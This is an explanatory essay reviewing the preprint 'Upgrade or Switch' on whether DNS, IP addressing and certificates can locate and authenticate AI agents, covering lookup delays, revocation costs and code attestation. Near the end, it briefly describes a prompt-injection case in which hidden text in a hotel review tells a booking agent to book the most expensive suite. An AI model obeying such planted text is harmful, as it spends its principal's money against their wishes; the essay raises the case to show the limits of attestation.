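# "Upgrade or Switch": Ramesh Raskar and coauthors on whether AI agents need a new trust infrastructure

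## What the paper asks and why its authors think agents strain the web

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps, keeps memory, and can start actions or other agents on its own. To work with someone else's agent, it has to find that agent, check who is responsible for it and decide how far to trust it. Browsers do something similar when they open a website. They rely on the Domain Name System (DNS) to turn names such as example.com into addresses and other records, and on public key infrastructure (PKI), the authorities, certificates and rules that tie a cryptographic key to a name.

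In June 2025 Ramesh Raskar of the MIT Media Lab and coauthors in Project NANDA, a research effort on networks of agents, asked whether the web's DNS, certificates and addressing can also serve an "Internet of AI Agents". *Upgrade or Switch* weighs three options: upgrading these systems while keeping them compatible with today's web, switching to a new system designed for agents, or combining the two. The authors expect a combination, with central indexes for agents in critical roles and federated networks with many operators for specialised agents. An index here is a directory that maps an agent's identifier to its location, abilities and credentials. In their closing pages they lean further towards replacement and suggest that agents may eventually need entirely new indexes.

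"Upgrade or Switch" is an arXiv preprint that its authors marked as work in progress and open for comments. They ran no experiments and built no prototype for it, so their figure of under 50 milliseconds for how fast agents could cross from one index to another is an unmeasured design target. In July 2025 they revised the text, changing "New Registry Architecture" in the title to "Next-Gen Trusted Architecture" and mostly replacing "registry" with "index" in the body, although "index/registry" remains in places. The new word matches the NANDA Index, the agent directory that the project proposed the same month.

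NANDA stands for Networked AI Agents in Decentralized Architecture. Raskar founded the project in 2025 with Gunjan Sinha, according to the conference page for Raskar and Gorskikh's *The Agentic Web and the Bazaar Era of AI* (2026). It is now the flagship of the Foundation for Agentic Networks. Raskar also leads related research at MIT, for which companies can pay $50,000 per research theme, according to the MIT Media Lab's project page, *NANDA*. A short follow-up, Raskar and Chari's *Foundations for the Agentic Web* (2026), appeared in the companion proceedings of the ACM Web Conference. NANDA builds the kind of index that the paper recommends, which is a reason to check the paper's numbers, though it does not make the argument wrong.

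Raskar's public case is about ownership as much as speed. According to Walsh's *Who will own the AI agent economy?* (MIT Sloan, July 2026), he compares the present to the mainframe era of computing and expects a "PC era" in which every person and organisation has their own agents. But he told his audience that nine out of ten paths lead to agents under corporate control. *Upgrade or Switch* raises the same worry, pointing out that when an agent lives at a web address on someone else's platform, the platform controls its name, its encryption and how fast it responds. This argument does not depend on huge numbers of agents or millisecond lookups. It is weaker against DNS than against platforms, because an organisation that registers its own domain and runs its own server already controls its name, though most individuals do neither.

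### How a browser finds and checks a website

Four systems matter to the paper's argument. Three of them do their work each time someone opens a page for the first time:

1. **DNS finds the address.** The user's device sends the name to a resolver, a server that looks up DNS records for users and keeps copies for a time. If the resolver has no fresh copy, it queries the root servers, then the servers for .com, then the servers that the owner of example.com has chosen. Each record carries a time to live (TTL), the period for which the resolver may reuse its copy.
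2. **IP addressing carries the traffic.** The reply contains an IP address, a number that tells routers where to send data. Routers in the core of the internet keep tables of address blocks, each of which may cover thousands of machines. The older version, IPv4, has about 4.3 billion addresses. Its successor, IPv6, has 2^128.
3. **A certificate ties the server to the name.** A certificate authority issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain. The browser checks the authority's signature, the name and the expiry date, and the server proves that it holds the matching private key. The user then has an encrypted connection to whoever controls example.com. The certificate carries no information about whether that party is honest or what software it runs.

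The fourth system, WHOIS, is a lookup service for a domain's registration details, such as the company that sold it, the dates and sometimes the owner. It plays no part in loading the page. Its successor, the Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP), returns much the same information in a format that software can read easily.

Raskar and coauthors say that a changed DNS record can take 24 to 48 hours to reach every user, that routers cannot hold a separate entry for every agent, and that authorities cannot cancel certificates quickly enough. They also object that RDAP describes who owns a domain but has no standard place to record what an agent can do or what permissions it holds.

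### Four stages and three thresholds

"Upgrade or Switch" describes the web coming under strain in four stages. In the first three, engineers extended the existing systems enough to cope.

| Stage | What it is | Who sets it up | How existing systems cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoints | Pages, images and simple scripts that wait for a request | Human administrators | DNS, caches and ordinary certificates are enough |
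| Services | Always-on interfaces that other programs call | Development and security teams | Teams add service discovery and certificates on both sides; changes take hours or days |
| Workers | Cloud functions that start on an event and may vanish a second later | Automation that people wrote | Cloud providers add fine-grained permissions; revocation can take minutes |
| Agents | Programs that pursue goals, move between hosts and start helpers | People at first, then other agents | The authors think existing systems fail here |

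The argument depends on agents making decisions that people make for workers. A person, or a script that a person wrote, gives each worker its identity and permissions in advance. An agent may pick a partner that nobody chose beforehand, or create a helper that nobody planned. Short lifespans don't distinguish agents from workers, since thousands of workers can already start and stop within seconds, and the authors accept that the web copes with this.

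The authors derive three thresholds from this. An agent must be able to discover, evaluate and negotiate with unknown peers in milliseconds. It must be able to hand over part of its authority and take it back immediately. It must also offer cryptographic proof of its behaviour, meaning signed evidence of which code it runs and a log of its actions that no one can alter unnoticed.

An AI travel agent might give a helper permission to spend $300 on a hotel. If the helper starts buying flights, the travel agent needs to cancel the permission before the next payment goes through. Today the helper would probably hold an OAuth token, a temporary credential that lets one program act on someone else's account. Raskar and coauthors object that such tokens can remain valid for minutes. A certificate for the travel company's domain would show that the company controls its web address, but the hotel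 still wouldn't know what the helper's code does or who sent it.

The authors call these changes qualitative because, in their view, agents contradict what the old systems assume: that updates can spread slowly, that humans issue credentials and that identity belongs to a domain. This is convincing for proof of behaviour, which an ordinary web certificate was never meant to supply, but less so for discovery and revocation, where the authors state the gap as a length of time. Going from minutes to milliseconds is a very large change of degree, which could force a redesign if agents really need that speed. The authors list the required discovery time among their "unknown unknowns", mention 5, 50 and 500 milliseconds as possibilities, and say that nobody has measured the threshold. Their reference list gives 150 milliseconds to 2 seconds as the typical response time of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model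 from 2024. For an agent that takes that long over each step, a 50-millisecond lookup would add a modest delay.

Delegation across organisations better supports a qualitative claim. Inside one company's cloud, an agent that starts a helper can use the same permission system that workers use, and the company can shut both down. There is no shared administrator once the helper belongs to another firm or has to convince a stranger's agent that it acts for a particular customer. Many agents may only ever work inside one company, so the strain on the web depends partly on how many work across organisations.

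### How many agents there are

Raskar and coauthors write of trillions of agents without giving a source or a date. They use this number to estimate, for instance, the cost of renting an IPv4 address for every agent and the size of a list of cancelled certificates. Raskar repeated it in a November 2025 conference session, *The Dawn of the Agent Economy*, about a future with trillions of agents as buyers and sellers. In a 2026 talk he said that the internet would "eventually" host trillions. On the timing, Walsh quotes him wondering whether it will take ten years, five or two, and adding "I don't know".

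Counts of agents that anyone can reach on the public internet are far smaller. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google released in April 2025, lets an organisation advertise an agent by publishing a small file called an Agent Card at a standard location on its domain. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million domains for these files and found 310 valid ones, about one for every 116,000 domains.

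Tool servers are more common. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects AI systems to outside tools and data, and an MCP server is the program that offers them. Agents use these servers, but the servers are usually not agents themselves, so these counts measure the tools available to agents more than the number of agents. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, started with 28,715 candidates from two security search engines and confirmed 7,973 live servers by completing the protocol's opening exchange with each. *MCP Servers on the Internet*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, reports 12,520 services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Censys began collecting this data only on 24 April, so much of the increase may reflect better scanning. A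 trillion is nearly 50 million times the highest of these figures.

The counts do support the authors on one point, that such servers are awkward to find. *Exposed by Design* (2026) had to search eleven kinds of source, from software package registries to certificate logs, to confirm 640 production MCP servers in July 2026. It says that these servers are not registered in DNS. That is too strong if it means they have no domain names, since Censys found 4,823 services that answer only when the caller supplies a hostname. DNS does lack a record in general use that marks a host as an MCP server.

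A public scan also misses every agent inside a company network or on someone's laptop. The market research firm IDC puts active agents worldwide at 28.6 million in 2025 and 79.4 million in 2026, and forecasts about 2.2 billion for 2030, according to TMTPost's *IDC：2030年全球活跃Agent数量或将超过22亿个*, a Chinese news item from July 2026. The founder of the Chinese technology company Baidu had proposed this measure earlier that year. If IDC's figures are roughly right, nearly all of today's agents run where strangers cannot call them. Many don't need to be callable. An agent that only sends requests needs credentials but, like a browser, doesn't need its own domain name.

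Hardware also limits how many agents can run. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, a summary of research at Epoch AI, Li and Bye (2026) used projected shipments of the memory that AI chips need to estimate how many agents the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run at once. They estimated tens to hundreds of millions on today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on a cheaper one. Their estimate leaves out small models on phones and household devices, where Raskar expects many agents to run ("every fridge, every light"). Still, a trillion agents is more than 500 times their higher figure.

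Trillions of agents become plausible if the count includes more than those running at once. If each of those 1.9 billion sessions lasted one hour and another agent then took its place, more than 16 trillion agents would run in a year. Agents that sleep most of the time would also add to the total of registered names without using much hardware. Raskar and coauthors do not say which count they mean, and the choice affects which part of the web is strained. Agents reachable at the same moment, each at its own address, would strain routing tables. Short-lived agents that each need a certificate would strain a certificate system, even if few exist at once. Some of their objections need far fewer than a trillion agents, and they apply the one about routing tables to a billion as well.

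### The comparison with dial-up and broadband

The authors compare the arrival of agents with the move from dial-up to broadband to explain why a gradual upgrade may not be enough. The comparison partly supports their case. A dial-up modem placed a telephone call, blocked the line and disconnected at the end of each session. Broadband was faster and always on, and no improvement to the modem would have made a telephone call always on. Providers had to install new equipment at both ends of the line, and most households eventually threw out their dial-up modems.

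Broadband, however, often kept the old wires. DSL, an early and widespread form of broadband, ran over existing telephone lines, as the authors say. People who gave up dial-up also kept typing the same addresses, which DNS still resolved. The authors also note that engineers added HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's protocol, on top of plain HTTP. HTTPS is probably the closer precedent for a question about trust, and it added certificates to the web without replacing its names or addresses. Both cases are closer to the combination the authors expect than to a full switch.

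Raskar's more recent comparison, from the 2026 talk, has a similar difficulty. Raskar likened today's closed agent platforms to AOL, a 1990s online service with its own gated directory, and predicted that an open web of agents would follow. The comparison works as a warning about ownership, but the open web that overtook AOL ran on DNS. Raskar's co-speaker, Maria Gorskikh, told the same audience that existing websites would later be able to join the NANDA Index through DNS-AID, which connects agents to domains that their owners already hold.

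## Whether DNS and IP addresses can locate agents that move

When an agent moves to another machine, looking up its name may take too long or return its old address. Raskar and colleagues confuse these two problems when they contrast DNS updates that take 24 to 48 hours with agents that need answers in milliseconds. DNS already answers lookups in milliseconds. Address changes take longer to reach everyone, usually seconds or minutes, and a delay of a day or two is a rare worst case.

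### How long a lookup takes

Kernan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Public DNS Resolvers Meet Content Delivery Networks*, timed lookups of popular websites from 428 test devices. The median lookup took about 1.3 milliseconds through the internet provider's own resolver and 11 to 22 milliseconds through public resolvers such as Google's and Cloudflare's. The researchers had asked each resolver for the same name shortly before, so many answers came from stored copies. When an internet provider's resolver had to fetch the record again, the median rose to between 18 and 28 milliseconds.

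*Collusion Resistant DNS With Private Information Retrieval* (2025) gives median times, for a resolver with no useful cached records, of 16 milliseconds for the root servers, 16 for servers such as .com's and 12 for the domain's own, or roughly 44 milliseconds in total. Lookups take much longer in some places. Using 32 devices in Africa, Kernan and colleagues found that Google's resolver typically needed more than 160 milliseconds when it had no cached record.

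*Upgrade or Switch* calls DNS latencies "orders of magnitude too slow" for agents. That is wrong for lookups, at least by the paper's own latency budget, which allows an agent 0.25 to 3 seconds to fulfil an external goal.

### Where the 24 to 48 hours comes from

The authors write that updates can reach resolvers at large providers in seconds. They attribute the long figure, a worst case, to some consumer internet providers that keep copies of DNS records for too long or ignore short TTLs.

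"Upgrade or Switch" takes its figure of 24 to 48 hours from an article by DNS Made Easy, a company that hosts DNS records. Its owner, DigiCert, has an article with the same title on its own site, *DNS Propagation* (2024), which says that a few resolvers ignore TTLs shorter than 24 hours and on rare occasions hold a record for 48, but gives no measurements. Elsewhere DigiCert (2024) links delays of 24 to 48 hours to changes in a domain's name servers or DNS security records, and cites unnamed "recent studies" for a range of 2 to 24 hours for most other changes. An agent that changes host normally needs only a new address record.

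Their other source on slow updates, Gao and Venkataramani's 2019 study *Measuring Update Performance and Consistency Anomalies in Managed DNS Services*, found two separate causes of delay. The first is that the company hosting the record has to copy a change to all its own name servers. Three of the eight companies tested, including DNS Made Easy, did this within 5 seconds, while Google Cloud DNS took close to 50 seconds on average.

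The second cause is resolvers that keep using a record after its TTL expires. Gao and Venkataramani gave a record a TTL of 30 seconds, changed it every minute and had 937 devices around the world look it up. About two-thirds of the devices always got the current address. Just over 5% got answers that were out of date by more than two minutes on average, and the worst case was close to half an hour. Such delays are a problem for a moving agent, but they are much shorter than a day. The study's introduction mentions delays of hours or days, but those figures come from earlier work.

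In *TTL Violation of DNS Resolvers in the Wild* (2023), Bhowmick, Ashiq and colleagues tested many more resolvers. They had home computers fetch a web page, changed the page's address record, and had the same computers fetch the page again after the TTL ran out. Any computer that went to the old address had probably received an expired record. With a TTL of one minute, 8.74% of 8,524 resolvers kept the record too long. The share fell to 6.53% at five minutes and 0.31% at an hour.

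Resolvers that kept records past a longer TTL also did so with shorter ones, which suggests that they apply a fixed minimum. A resolver with a 24-hour minimum would therefore have failed the one-hour test, and only 14 of about 4,500 resolvers consistently failed it. Another 7% gave mixed results, so the true share may be somewhat higher. The problem also varies by country, and about 62% of the computers tested in China used a resolver that extended TTLs.

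An agent's developer can often avoid such resolvers by choosing a different one. For records with a TTL of 20 seconds, Kernan and colleagues found that about 5% of answers from internet providers' resolvers carried a longer TTL than the published one, compared with 0.2% from public resolvers. Špaček (2023) points out in *DS and DNSKEY low TTL experiments* that even resolvers that follow the standards may exceed a record's TTL, because a later standard lets them serve expired records when they cannot reach the domain's servers.

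### How often addresses change today

For *From req/res to pub/sub*, a 2025 paper for the networking workshop HotNets, Engelbart, Kosek and colleagues looked up the 10,000 most popular domains from one location in central Europe. The TTLs of the address records clustered at 20 seconds, 1 minute, 5 minutes, 10 minutes, 20 minutes and 1 hour. The researchers then checked each record 300 times, waiting one TTL between checks. Among IPv4 records with a TTL of five minutes or less, one in ten changed at least 71 times. With a TTL of ten minutes or more, at least nine records in ten never changed.

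For a 20-second record, 71 changes in 300 checks means a new address about every 85 seconds, so DNS already carries addresses that change very often. But many of these changes are probably load balancing, in which a large site spreads its visitors over many servers, and a visitor with an old address usually still reaches a working server. If an agent has moved, a client with its old address may reach nothing, or a machine that now belongs to someone else.

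The study measured the TTLs that domain owners publish and did not test whether resolvers obey them. It also took its measurements from one location, so they do not establish what users elsewhere receive.

### A booking agent changes host

Suppose that a hotel's booking agent moves to a new machine, and that its DNS record has a TTL of 60 seconds. A client's request passes through two caches, one at the resolver and one on the client's own computer. Engelbart and colleagues give the worst case as the number of caches multiplied by the TTL, which here is 120 seconds:

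1. At 12:00:00 the resolver fetches the old address and may keep it for 60 seconds.
2. At 12:00:01 the agent moves and the hotel changes the record.
3. At 12:00:59 the client asks the resolver and gets the old address.
4. If the client's computer starts a new 60-second count, it keeps the old address until 12:01:59.

The 120-second figure applies only if the second cache restarts the TTL, which caches normally prevent. A cache that has held a record for 10 seconds subtracts 10 seconds from the TTL before passing the record on, according to the monitoring company Catchpoint. In the example, the client would receive a TTL of 1 second and drop the address at 12:01:00.

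| Setup | Longest wait if caches pass on the remaining time | Longest wait if the second cache restarts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| TTL of 60 seconds | About 1 minute | About 2 minutes |
| TTL of 300 seconds | About 5 minutes | About 10 minutes |
| Stable gateway name | No DNS wait | No DNS wait |

The company that hosts the record may take up to a minute to update its name servers, and a resolver that ignores the TTL can delay the change further.

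For a planned move, the hotel can hide most of this delay by leaving the old machine running for a few minutes to forward requests. Bhowmick and colleagues describe operators doing something similar when they replace security keys, publishing the new record early and waiting one or two TTLs. Forwarding doesn't help if the old machine crashes or if the agent moves again before the wait is over. Raskar and colleagues have in mind agents that "re-host every few seconds", though they give no example of one. If such agents become common, ordinary DNS records could not keep up with them.

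Shortening the TTL helps only to a point. DNS counts TTLs in whole seconds, so the "sub-second TTLs" that Raskar and coauthors want caches to respect can only mean a TTL of zero. Some hosting companies permit zero, but according to DigiCert's *What does DNS propagation mean?*, the lowest value many resolvers recognise is 30 seconds.

A gateway lets the hotel move its booking agent without changing DNS. The name bookings.example.com always leads to the same gateway, which keeps a list of where each agent is running. When the booking agent moves, the hotel updates that list, and the next request goes to the new machine. Large websites already work much the same way. However, the gateway adds a step to every request, and if it fails, every agent behind it becomes unreachable. It also has to be able to reach the agent's new host, which is easy within one company but harder when an agent moves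 between companies.

### Sending changes instead of waiting for them

DNS can also notify clients when a record changes. *DNS Push Notifications* (Pusateri and Cheshire, 2020) describes a protocol in which the client opens an encrypted connection to its resolver and subscribes to a record. The resolver in turn subscribes to the domain's servers, which send each change as it happens. If the resolver does not support this, the client can look for a server that does and subscribe there directly.

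Raskar and colleagues list DNS Push as an upgrade that could bring near-instant updates. Its designers were thinking first of service discovery, such as a computer keeping its list of nearby printers up to date, but the mechanism works for any DNS record. A server may refuse subscriptions, and a client should not routinely keep one open around the clock just in case it needs the data. These limits suit an agent that follows a partner for the length of a job, but not one that permanently tracks thousands of possible partners.

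DNS Push has been a proposed standard since June 2020, but it is unclear how many resolvers and name servers support it. Afek and Litmanovich (2024), in *Decoupling DNS Update Timing from TTL Values*, think it might suit a household device that stays connected to its manufacturer. They consider it a poor fit for browsers, which would need lasting connections to many websites. Agents with many partners would have the same difficulty.

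Engelbart and colleagues built a prototype with a similar subscription model on Media over QUIC, a newer protocol that engineers are developing mainly for live video. Relays can combine many subscriptions into one, so the domain's server doesn't have to contact every client itself. The prototype reduced repeated requests and delivered changes without waiting for the TTL to expire, but the researchers published no timings.

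Subscription traffic looks manageable. Raskar and his coauthors calculate that a computer subscribed to 1,000 domains, each changing every 10 seconds, would receive about 240 kilobits per second. But every subscription takes up memory at both ends, and the computers have to keep checking that the connection still works. A long-lived subscription also leaves a record of which names the client was interested in.

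The first lookup also gets slower, because a resolver with no existing connection needs at least three round trips to the domain's server, compared with one for ordinary DNS. Reusing a connection brings this back to one. Subscriptions would therefore help agents that work with the same partners repeatedly, but could slow down agents that mostly contact strangers once, the case Raskar and colleagues emphasise.

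Afek and Litmanovich propose a simpler method, in which each resolver would download a list of domains whose addresses had recently changed, about once a minute, and delete its copies of those records. They designed it for domains that change address less than once a month, about 83% of the 200 they sampled, and would leave the rest to ordinary DNS. The method would suit a booking agent that moves twice a year, but not one that moves every minute.

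### One IP address for every agent

Raskar and colleagues also consider giving each agent its own permanent IP address. They rightly reject the idea, although several of their calculations are wrong.

"Upgrade or Switch" estimates that leasing IPv4 addresses for a trillion agents, at an average of $0.40 each a month, would cost $400 billion a month. But there are only 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, so more than 230 agents would have to share each one. Leasing every IPv4 address at that price would cost about $1.7 billion a month. The paper also says that a trillion separate routes would make today's routing table, which has about a million routes, a million times longer. One route for each possible IPv4 address would make it about 4,300 times longer.

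IPv6 has more than enough addresses, so the objection there is mainly about routing. Adding a billion routes to a table of a million would make it about a thousand times longer. "Upgrade or Switch" appears to say a million times, which would be right for a trillion agents. Its starting figure of a million IPv6 routes also looks too high, since it is the same as the figure for the longer-established IPv4 table. If the real number were 250,000, adding a billion routes would make the table about 4,000 times longer. Routers could not handle a table of any of these sizes, so the objection holds despite the errors.

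The estimate for reverse DNS, which turns IP addresses back into names, has a similar problem. "Upgrade or Switch" predicts that signed records for billions of agents will take up petabytes. At a generous one kilobyte each, a billion records would take up one terabyte, a thousandth of a petabyte.

Core routers can store one entry for a whole block of addresses instead of one for each agent. A cloud company announces one large block, and its own routers direct traffic to the individual machine. A single standard IPv6 subnet has 2^64 addresses, so a trillion agents in one company's network could share one entry in the global routing table. *Upgrade or Switch* recommends this kind of grouping in its upgrade option, so its routing objection applies only to agents that need a separate global route.

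Grouping stops working when an agent moves to a different company's network. Its old address belongs to the first company's block, so traffic for that address will keep going to the first company. The agent needs a new address, and its open connections will usually break. Other agents then have to learn the new address through DNS or some other directory, which brings back the update delay.

"Upgrade or Switch" is right that an IP address makes a poor permanent identity. The paper adds that many devices change their IPv6 addresses every few hours or days for privacy, but this is a smaller obstacle because those temporary addresses are mainly for outgoing connections and a server can keep a fixed one as well. Its more important point is that an address doesn't prove who owns the agent or what code it runs.

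Many networks also still lack IPv6. Raskar and colleagues put its share of global traffic at about 44% in May 2025. The next month, Engelbart and colleagues found IPv6 address records for 2,870 of the 10,000 most popular domains and IPv4 records for 8,435. Many clients could not reach an agent that had only an IPv6 address unless someone ran a translation service. Raskar and colleagues estimate that a worldwide rollout of IPv6 and DNS Push would take 12 to 18 months, which seems very optimistic given that IPv6 is more than two decades old.

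### Agents with a name on someone else's platform

Most of these routing problems disappear if a platform hosts many agents behind a few IP addresses. It can name them example.com/Agent1 or Agent1.example.com and direct each request internally, much as the hotel's gateway does. Raskar and colleagues estimate that a platform might need 10 to 100 times the roughly 100,000 routing rules that the content delivery company Akamai sends to each of its locations. That would be one to ten million rules, which is a lot to keep current, but an ordinary database could easily hold them.

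They object mainly to the control this gives the hosting platform. An agent that leaves the platform loses its name, and everyone who used that name has to find the agent again. Because the platform decrypts incoming traffic, it can also see who contacts the agent and what they ask. Agents on different platforms would need common protocols to talk to each other.

An owner who has a domain can keep an agent's name the same when it moves by pointing the domain at each new host and waiting for the TTL to expire. "Upgrade or Switch" instead proposes giving each agent a cryptographic identifier and having a registry supply its current web address. The agent would also keep its name under this system, and other agents could check a signature made with its key. A registry could store revocation information alongside the address.

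Under either solution, a platform that runs the agent's code and decrypts its messages can still read them, whatever name the agent uses. To prevent that, the owner would have to run the agent on their own machine or use hardware that hides the data from the host. With a new registry, as with DNS, clients that store the answers can also end up with an address the agent has left. They can avoid this by never storing answers, but then they have to make a new lookup for every request.

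## Whether certificates can support revocation and accountability

Out-of-date permissions are more dangerous than out-of-date addresses. An agent with an old address for its partner usually just fails to connect, but a compromised agent can keep acting for its owner until the parties it deals with learn that the owner has cancelled its permissions. Raskar and colleagues accept that web certificates can now be issued in less than a minute using ACME, a protocol that automates the process. But they say that revoking a certificate, which means cancelling it before it expires, can take minutes or hours.

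Raskar and his coauthors are right about the revocation delay, and for browsers it is often much longer than they say. But the delay matters less than it appears, because a web certificate doesn't give an agent permission to spend money. The owner can grant and cancel that permission through a different system.

### How a browser learns that a certificate is no longer valid

Suppose that a thief copies the private key of a travel company's website. The thief can now impersonate the site to anyone whose traffic they can redirect. The company asks its certificate authority to revoke the certificate, and browsers can find out in several ways:

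1. With a certificate revocation list (CRL), the authority adds the certificate's serial number to a signed list. Browsers download the list and look for the number.
2. With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser asks the authority about that one certificate and gets a signed answer, which is valid for a limited time.
3. With OCSP stapling, the website fetches the signed answer in advance and sends it along with the certificate. The thief can do the same with the last good answer until it expires.
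4. With short-lived certificates, nobody needs to spread the news. The company gets a new certificate for a new key, and the stolen one expires within days.

The thief can get around stapling by leaving the answer out. To prevent this, a website could request a certificate with a "Must-Staple" mark, which tells browsers to refuse the connection if the answer is missing.

Raskar and colleagues propose stapled proofs for their upgrade option, but the web was already moving away from OCSP. Let's Encrypt, one of the largest certificate authorities, announced in *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* that it would refuse requests for Must-Staple certificates from 7 May 2025, the month before *Upgrade or Switch* appeared. It shut down its OCSP service that August. Aas (2025) explains in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* that the main reason was privacy, because each OCSP request told the authority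 which website someone at a particular IP address was visiting. Stapling avoids that problem but still needs an authority to produce the OCSP responses.

Certificate lifetimes are getting shorter instead. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which no certificate issuer or browser maker opposed, cuts the maximum from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. Its supporters argue that CRLs and OCSP do not adequately protect users at the internet's current scale. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 (Helme, *Shorter certificates are coming*). Since January 2026, Let's Encrypt has offered certificates that last 160 hours, just under a week. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, calls revocation "an unreliable system" that can leave people exposed for up to 90 days. But website owners have to ask for the shorter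 certificates, and as of July 2026 the vast majority of Let's Encrypt's certificates still lasted 90 days (Let's Encrypt, *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*).

Firefox has greatly improved revocation lists. Mozilla's *CRLite* describes a system that compresses all known revocations, about four million, into an average download of 300 kilobytes a day. Firefox updates its copy every 12 hours and checks it without contacting a server. Chrome's equivalent list includes only about 1% of revocations. Firefox may therefore accept a stolen certificate for half a day or more after it is revoked, and Chrome may accept it until it expires.

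Raskar and colleagues predict that revocation lists would become unmanageably large with trillions of certificates, but they don't estimate the size. According to Mozilla, the ordinary lists take up 300 megabytes, or about 75 bytes per revocation. If authorities revoked 1% of a trillion certificates, the lists would grow to roughly 750 gigabytes. Firefox's compressed version, which starts from a 4-megabyte snapshot, would need about 10 gigabytes if it grew in proportion, plus 750 megabytes of updates a day. Even the compressed version would be too large for a small agent on a phone, but a server that checks certificates for many agents could store it easily.

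### Agents that start the connection

A web certificate identifies the server that receives a connection. A helper agent that contacts a hotel is the client, so it needs another way to identify itself. Until recently, it could have used a certificate from a public authority, because many of these certificates covered both servers and clients. Google's Chrome now requires authorities to separate the two roles. Let's Encrypt's *Ending TLS Client Authentication* (2025) announced that its certificates would cover only servers and recommended private certificate authorities for many of the other uses. Google Trust Services' *Client Authentication Certificates (clientAuth) Deprecation* (2025) describes a similar withdrawal.

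A company that runs its own certificate authority isn't bound by the browser rules, so it can issue certificates that last five minutes and design its own way to cancel them. But a hotel has no reason to trust a travel company's private authority until the two have made some arrangement. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which each agent has a private certificate for use within its own organisation and a second one, which traces back to a public authority, for dealing with outsiders.

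### A thief with a helper's key

The travel agent from the earlier example now lets its helper book hotel rooms for up to $300 each. At 12:00 a thief copies the helper's key and starts booking a $300 room every ten seconds. The owner notices at 12:10 and revokes the helper's authority. By then the thief has made 60 bookings and spent $18,000.

What happens next depends on how the hotels check the helper. If they accept a signed proof that the helper is in good standing, the thief can keep using the latest one until it expires. In the worst case the thief obtained it just before the owner acted. Shorter proofs reduce the loss, but someone has to sign them more often. The number of renewals per second is the number of agents divided by the lifetime in seconds:

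| Lifetime of proof | Most bookings after revocation | Cost at $300 each | Renewals per second, one trillion agents | Renewals per second, 79.4 million agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours | 57,600 | $17.3 million | 1.7 million | 140 |
| 1 hour | 360 | $108,000 | 280 million | 22,000 |
| 1 minute | 6 | $1,800 | 17 billion | 1.3 million |
| 100 milliseconds | 1 | $300 | 10 trillion | 790 million |

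The last column uses IDC's estimate of active agents in 2026. According to Aas, Let's Encrypt's OCSP service handled a little over 140,000 requests per second at its busiest, and a content delivery network answered about nine in ten of those from stored copies. One-hour proofs for a trillion agents would need 2,000 times as many transactions per second. One-minute proofs for today's agents would need about nine times as many, which several large issuers could probably share.

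Shortening the proof's lifetime from one hour to one minute saves up to $106,200 in this example. Shortening it from one minute to 100 milliseconds saves another $1,500 but multiplies the signing load by 600. By then, the ten minutes the owner took to notice the theft matter far more than the proof's lifetime. A limit on total spending would help more than either reduction. If the card company refuses everything after the first $300, the thief gets $300 however long the proof lasts. The card company can enforce this limit because it already sees every payment.

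Raskar and colleagues are inconsistent about how long proofs should last. In the text they ask for proofs that "expire in milliseconds", but their comparison table gives the upgrade option a lifetime of one minute. A one-minute lifetime is feasible for far more agents than one of milliseconds, but it is hard to reconcile with their complaint that OAuth tokens "linger for minutes".

### Checking before every action

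The hotels could instead ask the travel company's server before each booking whether the helper still has permission. A thief would then have only about as long to act as a message takes to cross the network, usually tens of milliseconds. A proof that lasts 100 milliseconds would give a thief about as little time. An agent built on GPT-4o takes longer than that for each step, so it would need a new proof for every action. The load would then depend on how often agents act, and idle agents would add none.

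The drawback is that hotels can't safely accept bookings while the checking server is down. If they refuse bookings, all of the company's honest agents stop working, and if they accept them, a thief can avoid the check by knocking the server offline.

Even organisations that specialise in issuing certificates have long outages. Let's Encrypt's *2025.07.21 Complete API outage* (2025) describes almost eight hours in which the authority could not issue certificates normally, after an upgrade to its DNS resolvers went wrong. Google Trust Services (2026) recorded an incident of nearly ten hours in February 2026, during which it stopped issuing certificates to roll out a fix. Websites with 90-day certificates had weeks to spare, but agents relying on one-hour proofs from the same source would all have lost them within an hour. Some services already depend on new certificates from hour to hour.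 MongoDB, a large database company, reported in *Impaired Cluster Operations due to Lets Encrypt Outage* (2026) that problems at Let's Encrypt disrupted its operations in May 2026.

A sensible design would probably check more often when the risk is higher. An agent that reads a public timetable could rely on an hour-old proof, while one that transfers money could check every time. Raskar and colleagues ask for instant revocation without making this distinction.

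### What a code check can prove

Even with faster revocation, a hotel would have no evidence of which code an agent runs. Raskar and colleagues suggest providing this evidence, known as attestation, by tying each certificate to a software bill of materials, a signed list of the components in a program. A verifier could compare the components with hashes, short values computed from files that change if anyone alters the files.

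Such a list only describes the software that someone registered, which may not be the software now running. A secure chip in the host machine can measure the code as it loads and sign the result, so the hotel could confirm that the helper runs, say, version 4.2 of a known booking program. The hotel could then detect a host that had secretly swapped the program, or reject a version with a known flaw.

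Attestation can confirm which code an agent is running, but not what the agent will do, because a language model's actions depend on its input. If an agent is booking a hotel, a review it reads could contain hidden text that instructs it to book the most expensive suite. The agent's code and its hash would stay the same. "Upgrade or Switch" lists this attack, known as prompt injection, among the dangers for agents, but doesn't explain how attestation would help against it.

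Including an agent's memory in the hash is also a problem, because the hash then changes every time the agent learns something and the verifier has nothing fixed to compare it with. But a hash that excludes the memory misses something that shapes the agent's behaviour. And when the model runs on another company's servers, the agent's owner can only attest to the program that calls the model. The Linux Foundation (2026) plans an Agent Name Service that would let users check whether an agent's code and history are "authentic and unchanged". This would help against tampering, but an agent can misbehave without any change to its code.

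### Logs, directory crossings and shutdown

Raskar and his coauthors also ask for tamper-evident logs of what agents do. In a simple version, each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so anyone who edits an old entry has to recalculate all the later hashes. An outside party that kept a recent hash will notice that it no longer matches. After a disputed booking, the travel company could show that its log had not changed since the day of the purchase.

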